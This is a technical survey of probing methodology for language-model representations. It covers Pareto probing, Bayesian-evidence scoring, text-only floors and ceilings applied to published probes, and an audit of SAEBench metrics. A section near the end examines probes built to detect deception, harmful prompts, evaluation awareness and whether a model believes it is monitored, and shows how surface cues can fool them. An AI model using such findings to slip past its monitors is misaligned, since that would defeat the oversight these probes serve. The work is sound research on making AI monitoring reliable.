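The differences under the online code in the first two rows are small enough to call ties. The last row is more serious because the variational code ranks a trained layer below a random one.

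Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that such scores depend on the prior. A researcher can give almost any probe a short description by choosing a suitable prior. The online code has no explicit prior over the weights, but its result still depends on the training procedure and the block sizes.

### Reporting the whole curve

*Pareto Probing* proposes to stop looking for the one right level of complexity. For each representation, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. They keep the probes on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other probe beats on both. If one representation's frontier lies above another's everywhere, it wins at every level of complexity. They also summarise each curve by its hypervolume, the area under the frontier divided by the greatest complexity allowed:

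$$\text{PH}(m) = \frac{1}{\kappa_{\max}} \int_0^{\kappa_{\max}} a_m(\kappa) \, d\kappa$$

Here $a_m(\kappa)$ is the best accuracy that any probe of complexity $\kappa$ or less achieves on representation $m$.

They measured complexity in several ways. Two apply to a linear probe's weight matrix: its rank, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses, and its nuclear norm, which also reflects how large the weights are. A third is how well an MLP can memorise shuffled labels. The table gives the hypervolumes for parts of speech, with BERT first and fastText second.

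| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

BERT leads on every measure in English and fastText on every measure in Turkish. In the other three languages, the leader depends on the measure of complexity. This dependence is the main weakness of the method, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call measuring complexity a very open problem. They also advise against publishing hypervolumes without the curves.

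The cap $\kappa_{\max}$ is another normalisation constant. The nuclear norm has no natural maximum, so the cap was set to 400 for these tasks and 700 for parsing. Raising the cap shifts weight from the simplest probes to the best accuracy that any probe reaches. If two representations' curves cross, the choice of cap can change which one ranks higher.

They argue more broadly that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to distinguish between representations. Looking up each word's most common tag is already 86% accurate in English. On full dependency parsing, which recovers the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, BERT's English hypervolume is 0.57 and fastText's is 0.40, using the memorising measure. But harder tasks don't settle every comparison, and fastText still leads in Marathi by 0.27 to 0.25.

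### Giving each representation its own probe

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, take fairness to mean that each representation gets the probe that suits it best. They score pairs of a representation and a probe by the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the pair assigned to the correct labels before any training. A representation's score is its best result over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probe specifications:

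$$\text{score}(R) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \int p(\pi \mid f)\, p(f \mid h_R, P)\, df$$

- $\pi$ are the labels and $h_R$ the representations of the examples.
- $f$ are the outputs of a probe on those examples.
- $P$ specifies the probe's architecture and a prior over its weights, and so determines which outputs are likely in advance.

A specification that is too simple can't produce the correct labels, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over so many other patterns that the correct one gets little. The score therefore penalises complexity without a separate term for it.

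Immer and colleagues applied this to 28 tasks, and random representations never beat trained ones. On the word-level tasks, the best probe for a trained representation usually had at least one hidden layer, which is evidence against using linear probes by default. FastText beat BERT on tense, and in Turkish it did best on every word-level task. Immer and colleagues suggest this is because fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words, which suits a language that forms words by adding strings of suffixes.

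The Turkish result is also an example of a robust ranking. FastText beats BERT on Turkish parts of speech by estimated mutual information, by all three hypervolumes in the table, and by Bayesian evidence. These studies used the same release of the Turkish data and a multilingual BERT, so they don't show that FastText would also beat a BERT trained specifically for Turkish.

Immer and colleagues argue that their method, unlike Pareto probing, doesn't depend on a measure of complexity. But the prior serves much the same purpose as one. They note that description length is equivalent to the evidence for a probabilistic model, so the objection about choosing a prior applies to their method too. Tuning the weight decay for each representation removes part of the freedom in choosing the prior, but researchers must still choose which architectures to consider. Immer and colleagues considered only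 linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units.

### What equal treatment requires

These proposals disagree about the goal of probing, but together they imply several conditions for a fair comparison. The simplest is that all systems should have the same examples, labels and training-test split. How the data is split also matters. For their word-level tasks, Immer and colleagues split the vocabulary so that no word appears in both parts. Memorised tags are then useless at test time, so control accuracy would be near chance for every system, and selectivity would rank systems much as accuracy does.

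Each system also needs the same tuning budget. Suppose a probe's accuracy across random hyperparameter settings is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 50 settings will then score on average about 0.54 points higher than the best of 5, which is nearly as large as the 0.6-point gap between ELMo's two layers. Using one fixed setting for every system isn't a good substitute, because it may suit some systems better than others, as the regularisation strength in the genome benchmark did.

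The range of probe complexity should also be the same for each system and wide enough to show a trend. If one system leads from the simplest probes to the most flexible, its lead isn't due to the choice of probe. If the curves cross, the crossing point is the useful finding, and a single ranking would hide it.

Standardisation matters whenever a probe has a penalty on its weights. If we multiply every coordinate of a representation by 10, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large. The nuclear norm of the weights then falls by a factor of 10, and an ordinary weight-decay penalty, which uses squared weights, falls by a factor of 100. The representation looks easier to read, although its content hasn't changed. The usual remedy is to rescale each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using the training data only. Rank doesn't depend on scale,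 so differences in scale may partly explain why the nuclear norm and the rank disagree in the table above.

A related problem probably affects another result in *Pareto Probing*. Among the simplest probes by nuclear norm, the best representation was a "one-hot" encoding, which identifies only the word. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the importance of word identity in such easy tasks. But they trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe and kept the other representations fixed. The vectors could therefore learn some of what the probe's weights would otherwise have to, and the nuclear norm doesn't count the vectors. A fair comparison would either count every trainable parameter towards complexity or freeze every representation.

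Differences in dimension are harder to deal with. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates and fastText's usually have 300. A linear probe for 17 parts of speech therefore has 13,056 weights on BERT and 5,100 on fastText, not counting offsets. The larger probe can fit more patterns, but it also needs more data to fit them well, so the difference could favour either system.

Making the parameter counts equal makes the probes unequal in rank. Factoring the BERT probe's weight matrix in two limits its rank to $r$ and leaves $r \times (768 + 17)$ weights, so $r$ can be at most 6 if the total is to stay under 5,100. The BERT probe then has to separate 17 tags using six directions, while the fastText probe has no such limit. Giving both probes the same rank makes them equally flexible in that sense, but the BERT probe then has more than twice as many weights.

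Other adjustments have their own drawbacks. Padding fastText's vectors with zeros equalises the number of weights, but the added weights have no effect because they multiply zeros. The same is true of the zeros in conditional probing. Reducing BERT to its 300 main directions equalises both the number of weights and the available rank, but it may discard the information in question. It is sensible to run the comparison at both full size and equal size, and to trust the order if both agree.

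The main choice is whether to use the same probe for every system or the best probe for each. If an engineer plans to monitor a model with a linear probe, the comparison should use linear probes throughout, and it is fair for a representation that needs a hidden layer to score lower. Allowing only linear probes would be unfair if the goal is to find which representation makes a property easiest to learn by any reasonable method. Each representation should then get its own best probe, chosen from the same set with the same number of trials.

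## Floors and ceilings for published language model probes

A fair comparison between two representations can still leave open whether either adds anything to the text the model was given. Garg, an independent researcher working alone, examines this for several well-known probing results in an October 2026 preprint. Because the preprint is so recent, others have had little time to check it, but its floors for language models are easy to recompute because they need only the published inputs, labels and data splits.

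### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Let $T$ be the probe's target, $I$ everything the model receives as input, and $O$ a restricted part of that input. Garg defines the floor and the ceiling as

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

$\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance in the target $T$ that remains once $O$ is known, so the floor $\rho_O^2$ is the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$ alone. The ceiling $\rho_I^2$ is the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from the whole input. The normalised score is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that a probe recovers, $U = (R_H^2 - \rho_O^2)/(\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2)$, where $R_H^2$ is the probe's held-out score on the hidden states $H$.

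The model computes its hidden states from the input, so no probe can score above the true ceiling. However, a probe can score below the floor, making $U$ negative, because the hidden states may have lost information that $O$ contains.

### A shift that lowers the raw score

Garg's controlled example is the transformer that pools studies of the same effect. It receives 32 studies, each with a reported effect $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The studies' true effects also differ from one another by an amount $\tau^2$ that the model never sees. To pool the studies well, it should weight each one by its precision, $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total precision:

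$$T = \log \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The floor uses only the sampling variances, so a score well above it indicates that the hidden states contain information about $\tau^2$ that the model computed from the spread of the reported effects.

Garg then tests the model on data where sampling noise makes up a median of 71% of a study's variance, compared with 31% in training.

On this noisier data, the raw score falls from 0.64 to 0.40, but $U$ goes from 0.78 to 0.82. The raw score falls mainly because less can be inferred from the data, which lowers the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, rather than because the representation is much worse. Sampling noise now dominates the target, but the floor rises only from 0.01 to 0.09, so a score of 0.40 still requires some inference about $\tau^2$. The small rise in $U$ isn't meaningful, because its standard deviation across five training runs is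 0.06 to 0.08.

The probe's lead over the floor halves, from 0.63 to 0.31, as does the gain from conditional probing. Dividing by the headroom shows that the available information halved too, which subtracting a floor alone would not have shown.

The model's own predictions did get worse. In the largest model, the squared error rose twelvefold, and its ratio to the error of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$ rose from 1.03 to 2.08. Some of the increase in this ratio is unavoidable because the noisier data reveal less about $\tau^2$, but Garg didn't compute the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$. The steady $U$ therefore shows that a probe can still read the total precision, but not how well the model still uses it.

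The level of $U$ also depends on which decoders set the ceiling. With linear decoders throughout, the ceiling on data like the training data drops from 0.82 to 0.63, and $U$ is 0.95 there and 0.96 on the noisier data. With either ceiling, $U$ shows that the shift did little to the representation. But 78% is a share of everything the input reveals, while 95% is a share of what a linear decoder can extract from a prepared list of input features.

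### How headroom vanishes

Suppose the target depends on $O$ and a hidden variable $Z$, and the rest of the input, $X$, is evidence about $Z$. Headroom can vanish because the target stops depending on $Z$, or because $X$ stops revealing it. Garg proves an upper bound on the headroom $\Delta$ for each case:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2 \, \text{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2 \, \text{MI}(X; Z \mid O)}{2 \, \text{Var}(T)}$$

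- $L(O)$ is the fastest rate at which the target can change with $Z$. If it is near zero, knowing $Z$ adds nothing, and the floor rises to the ceiling.
- $M$ is the most that the target can change as $Z$ varies, and MI is the information (in nats) that $X$ gives about $Z$ beyond $O$. If MI is near zero, nobody can infer $Z$ from the data, and the ceiling falls to the floor.

In the example above, the headroom shrinks by about 0.44 because the ceiling falls by 0.36 and the floor rises by 0.08. Most of the loss therefore comes from the data being less informative about $\tau^2$.

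Garg varies the two causes separately in a simulation of gene activity in single cells, either by discarding some of the counts that serve as evidence or by making the target depend more on technical noise. The headroom is large only when the evidence is good and the target is sensitive.

On real cells, differences in the floor can make a model look much better on one dataset than on another. Probes on scGPT, a model trained on single-cell data, score 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But technical noise alone predicts 0.60 of the variance in the first and 0.13 in the second, so the model recovers similar shares of the headroom above that floor, 57% and 52%.

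### Text-only floors

For language models, Garg computes the floor from a surface description of the input, usually counts of short sequences of characters or words. This description can hold as much information as the input, because it comes from the same text. The floor therefore measures what a decoder can learn from the text using only the probe's training examples. The headroom is what the language model adds through its own training and computation.

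The ceiling is harder to estimate. Working out a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training examples don't contain, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, for example because several places share a name, the denominator is too large and any positive $U$ comes out too low. For a raw score of 0.88 and a floor of 0.61, $U$ is about 0.7 with a ceiling of 1 and 0.79 with a ceiling of 0.95.

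Underestimating either the ceiling or the floor raises $U$. Underestimating the floor adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which moves a fraction below 1 closer to 1. If the floor in this example were 0.51, $U$ would be 0.76. A better text decoder could always raise the floor, so the published values of $U$ are approximate, with errors in both directions.

### Places and dates

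Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Meta's Llama-2 language models represent where places are and when people lived or works appeared. They fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of each name. Garg's floor uses the two- to four-character sequences in the same names.

| Target | Floor | 7B model | 70B model | $U$ (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
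| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling explains a surprising amount about world places, but the probes recover most of what remains. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score is below that interval. Names there often contain a borough or a number, so the scores don't show whether either model has a map of the city or the probes are only picking up clues in the names.

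Normalising also reorders the targets. The 7B model has a raw score of 0.79 for predicting dates for both historical figures and entertainment, but its $U$ is 0.46 for historical figures and 0.75 for entertainment. Entertainment also moves above world places. Normalising doesn't change the order of the two models, because the 70B model scores higher on every target and both models share the same constants.

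### Othello boards

In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another of their own discs. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned the game only from lists of moves. Li and colleagues probed it for the state of each square, which they labeled black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues later labeled the squares relative to the player about to move, as mine, theirs or empty.

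The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg uses three floors, each with more information than the one before, and none of which works out any flips:

| Information in the floor | Floor | $U$, black/white, nonlinear probe | $U$, black/white, linear probe | $U$, mine/theirs, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
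| Also who first placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The last floor is the accuracy of predicting the board as if no disc ever flipped, which is 0.81 for the mine/theirs labels. The linear probe for black and white has an accuracy of 0.74, which is above the first floor but worse than ignoring flips. With the relative labels, a linear probe reaches 0.99 and keeps nearly all of its $U$. The evidence that the model tracks the board is therefore much stronger for the relative encoding.

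The figure of −0.30 is somewhat unfair to the linear probe because it uses a floor from boosted decision trees. If the floor also comes from a linear decoder, it is 0.76 and $U$ is −0.07. Li and colleagues, who trained on more positions, reported 0.76 to 0.79 for linear probes, about level with the linear floor or slightly above it. The evidence for a linear black-and-white board is weak either way, but the model doesn't clearly do worse than the linear floor.

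### Truth

Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, wording alone predicts truth at close to the chance level of 0.50. On two datasets that compare numbers, wording alone reaches 0.97 and 0.99, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on those is weak evidence that the activations encode truth rather than wording.

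Tests across datasets are more informative because clues in the wording of one dataset may not help on another. The table compares the text-only floor with the published probes on two sizes of Llama-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
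| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the models represent something beyond the wording. In the last two, the floor is below chance because clues learned from the training set tend to give wrong answers on the test set. Garg rightly doesn't compute $U$ in such cases, since the formula would give the 70B model a positive $U$ of 0.03 on negated cities even though its accuracy there is below chance.

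These rows also rank the models differently. The 13B model is far ahead on negated cities and far behind on "smaller than", so if a benchmark included only one of these tests, its ranking would seem to reflect model size when it depends on the choice of test.

### User attributes

Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. They used conversations generated by language models that played users with a given attribute. Garg's floor is a classifier that takes only the words as input.

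| Attribute | Floor | Published probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Every probe score lies within the floor's 95% interval, so these accuracies can't establish that the model internally represents its user. They can't refute it either, because the conversations reveal the attribute by design. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Training and testing the probes the same way would leave more room for them to score above the text classifier.

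Gender has the lowest raw score and the highest $U$, but this reversal means very little because gender's floor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.94, which puts $U$ between 0.45 and 0. When headroom is this small, Garg recommends comparing the raw score directly with the floor. Averaging $U$ over all four claims would be a particularly bad idea, because a one-point gain on age would count about 40 times as much as a one-point gain on entertainment dates.

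*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* avoids the unstable ratio.

This 2026 paper counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal states only if it beats two baselines, a text classifier and a rule that always guesses the most common label. It reports the probe's lead over the better baseline in percentage points. Because this lead isn't divided by the headroom, a small headroom can't inflate it, but it also doesn't show how much of the headroom the probe closed.

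### Nested baselines

In an appendix, Garg also computes nested floors, like those in the Othello table, for two other settings, with four floors each:

- **Chemistry.** A model for tabular data, fine-tuned to predict the difference between two electron energies in a molecule, also represents each energy separately. The floors start with the molecule's composition and charge, and add its shape, its charge separation and further physical properties. From the poorest floor to the richest, $U$ moves from 0.71 to 0.69 for one energy and from 0.86 to 0.82 for the other.
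- **Neuroscience.** Recordings from an animal's brain predict the force on its hand after a bump. The floors start with the hand's position beforehand, and add its speed, the existing force and recent trends. $U$ moves from 0.76 to 0.72 in one direction and from 0.58 to 0.53 in the other.

Garg concludes that the interpretation is stable, and the order within each pair holds throughout. But this is a fairly weak test, because the floors hardly differ. For the first energy, the floor rises only from 0.378 to 0.391, so $U$ could change little. In Othello, where the floor rises by 0.18, the conclusion about the linear black-and-white probe changes completely.

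Raising the floor far enough also changes the result for world places. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Another baseline uses entity vectors, each of which represents one place or person with a Wikipedia article. The values of $U$ below are calculated from these scores with a ceiling of 1.

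| Floor | Latitude: floor | $U$ of Llama-2-7B | Year of death: floor | $U$ of Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Entity vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With entity vectors as the floor, Llama-2's lead on latitude is much smaller, and its lead on year of death is indistinguishable from zero. But this floor tests something different from Garg's spelling floor, because the vectors already contain knowledge from a large body of text and are already matched to the right place or person, which Llama-2 has to identify from the name. Barenholtz treats them as proof that fixed word associations can be enough, rather than as an equal competitor to the model.

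A high $U$ for world places also doesn't show that the model has a detailed map. Predicting each place's latitude from the average for its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes and the true ones is only 0.35. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, every representation predicted the coordinates worse than the continent's own average would have.

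### Prompts that give away the answer

Text-only floors matter for safety too, because developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests or deception. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) computes a floor for prompts labelled safe or unsafe by fitting the same kind of classifier as the probe to the same examples, with word counts in place of activations. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier based on short word sequences detected malicious inputs with an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00, close to that of the probes.

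Some probes pass this comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a request requires, and included 220 requests with misleading surface clues. The probes beat a word-count classifier on these requests by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property probed. They also beat stronger text baselines, including sentence embeddings.

A prompt's layout can mislead a probe, as can its words. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary messages as benchmark questions, a probe trained this way classed 94.5% of them as evaluation. Training on both kinds of prompt in both formats reduced this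 to 7.2%. However, the ordinary messages in both formats came from one collection of chats, and the evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so the improved probe may partly recognise the source. A text-only floor on the same four groups would help to test this.

One researcher posted a starker example to an online forum in 2026. The probe was meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. A single tag in the prompt, marking the user as on the free tier, set the condition, and the probe separated the two conditions perfectly, with an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 1.00. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88.

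Deleting the tag doesn't quite support the researcher's conclusion that the probe was detecting the tag and not the model's belief. The tag was also how the model could tell that it was being monitored, so even a perfect probe for that belief should fall to chance without it. When the tag is present, a text classifier can score 1.00 by looking for it, so the floor equals the ceiling. When the tag is removed, nothing in the prompt reveals the condition, so the ceiling falls to chance. Neither case leaves any headroom between floor and ceiling, so neither score can show whether the probe detects the belief or the tag.

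In another of the audit's tests, pushing activations along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than pushing them along random directions did. This test was also inconclusive, because the behaviour of interest almost never occurred. A more informative test would state the monitoring condition in several unrelated wordings, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest, and train and test a text-only classifier on the same split.

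## The benchmark for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use probes to compare interpretability tools. The standard comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. They advise against combining the metrics into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary. But each metric averages over tasks and has its own settings, such as how many latents to probe or ablate.

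*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of the benchmark's evaluations. Chanin, who co-authored the benchmark, first checked that his setup reproduced the published scores of one SAE. Every score he compared was within 0.012 of the original, except one SCR setting, which was 0.042 lower.

### How SAEBench scores an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the model's activations into latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into approximate activations. The audited evaluations work as follows:

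- **Sparse probing.** For each yes/no task, researchers pick the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and fit a logistic regression to those latents alone. The score is held-out accuracy. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A probe for profession sees only male professors and female nurses in training, so it can rely on gender. Researchers ablate the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the probe on a balanced set.
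- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Researchers train one probe per class, such as a profession, and ablate the $N$ latents that matter most to one class. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes.
- **Automated interpretation.** A language model describes a latent, then predicts from the description which texts activate it.
- **RAVEL.** Researchers swap latent values between two entities to change one attribute, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. "Cause" measures whether the country changes, and "isolation" measures whether other attributes, such as the language, stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

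SCR has its own floor and ceiling:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept.

The Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own, was the main winner in *SAEBench*. It did best on sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption (a test for general latents that fail to activate because more specific ones activate instead). It did worse than two simpler designs, TopK and BatchTopK, on reconstruction.

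### Reseed noise and the smallest reliable difference

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic. Fixing the random seed makes a metric deterministic, but the score might still depend on which seed is chosen. Chanin therefore ran each evaluation with five seeds on the same SAE, which has 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. Since the SAE is the same each time, all the variation comes from the measurement. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

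| Score | CV | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, top 500 | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, top 10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
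| SCR, top 500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs, each scored once, must exceed before the gap is significant at the 95% level. If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and so a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known, the threshold would be $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. But Chanin has only an estimate $s$ from five runs, so he replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.776:

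$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \, s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP with 50 latents, the threshold is nearly as large as the score, so another SAE would have to score almost twice as high to be reliably better.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold, but by less than Chanin states. With $S$ seeds per SAE, his formula is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$, which gives $2.27s$ for three seeds and $1.46s$ for five. He reports roughly $1.6s$ and $1.0s$. Five seeds per SAE would lower the TPP threshold to 0.031, still a third of the mean score.

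The threshold is also set for a single comparison. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, we would expect about one pair to pass by chance.

RAVEL's low noise depends on weighting its two parts, cause and isolation, equally. Their standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average is only 0.001, so a seed that raises one must lower the other by almost the same amount. If cause counted twice as much as isolation, the standard deviation of the average would rise to about 0.007.

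Researchers usually want to compare SAE methods, not just two particular SAEs, so they need to know how much the score changes when they retrain an SAE, as well as the reseed noise. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores over five training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.009 for overall RAVEL. With that much variation, comparing two methods using one SAE each would require a gap of about 0.035 instead of 0.004. For sae-probes at $k=5$, the standard deviation was 0.002, the same as from reseeding. These SAEs were trained briefly on transformed activations, so the figures may not carry over exactly to other SAEs.

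### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of latents active per token, and two were Matryoshka SAEs. Each design had one version with 50 active latents and one with 100.

With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP both declined as training went on. For example, for the BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents, SCR fell by 0.060 and TPP by 0.062 per billion tokens. Chanin concludes that these scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The fitted slopes don't quite show this, because the fits leave out the untrained SAE and the first 100 million tokens.

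Ablating 500 latents is also extreme. *SAEBench* uses 20 for its main results, and Karvonen and colleagues had already found that the patterns they saw with 5 to 50 latents do not hold at 500. TPP does better when fewer latents are ablated. It rose in all four SAEs with up to 10 latents and in three of four with 20, but fell in all four with 50 or more.

SCR is harder to defend because it fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs, even with 10 latents. With 20 latents, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for the BatchTopK SAE with 50 active latents, but rose by 0.008 for its Matryoshka counterpart. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR therefore depends partly on training length. Each SAE was trained only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

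If a metric's score falls during training, the metric may be wrong, or the SAE may be getting worse at keeping concepts apart even as its reconstruction improves. For example, it could be splitting one concept across more and more latents. Deciding between these explanations requires SAEs whose quality is known.

### SAEs with known true features

Chanin used a synthetic model, SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates activations by adding up known directions, the true features. Some of its 16,384 features are arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He then scored the SAEs on two metrics, GT-MCC and GT-F1. GT-MCC pairs an SAE's decoder directions with true features and averages the cosine similarities. GT-F1 measures whether latents fire when the matching features do.

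The table gives rank correlations between the benchmark scores and these two measures. The sparse probing rows are for tasks that test whether one feature is active.

| Score | Latents used | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
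| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

With 500 latents, SCR gives better SAEs lower scores by either measure. With 10 latents it looks acceptable, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is probably because the perfect SAE stores each feature in a single latent. A spurious concept involves only one or two features, so ablating ten latents removes at least eight that are unrelated to it. If so, a fixed $N$ would penalise the SAEs that isolate concepts best, and more severely as $N$ grows.

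The evidence on TPP is less consistent, since no single number of latents passes the tests on both real and synthetic SAEs. On real SAEs, TPP gave sensible results with 10 latents but declined with 500. On synthetic SAEs, its correlation with GT-MCC is about zero with 10 latents and highest with 500.

Sparsity may explain some of these correlations. As more latents are active, GT-MCC tends to rise or level off, while GT-F1 mostly falls. A score that simply increased with the number of active latents would therefore correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1, as TPP does with 500 latents. Karvonen and colleagues had noticed that TPP tends to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 active latents. Comparing SAEs at equal sparsity would be a cleaner test, although the synthetic set has only five SAEs at each level.

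Even the batch size used to train the probes affects SCR. Raising it from 16 to 64 examples per update lowered SCR's correlation with GT-MCC from 0.79 to 0.54. Chanin also reports that the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the synthetic model, and considers this range too wide to be noise. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and with five items, the rank correlation between unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.5.

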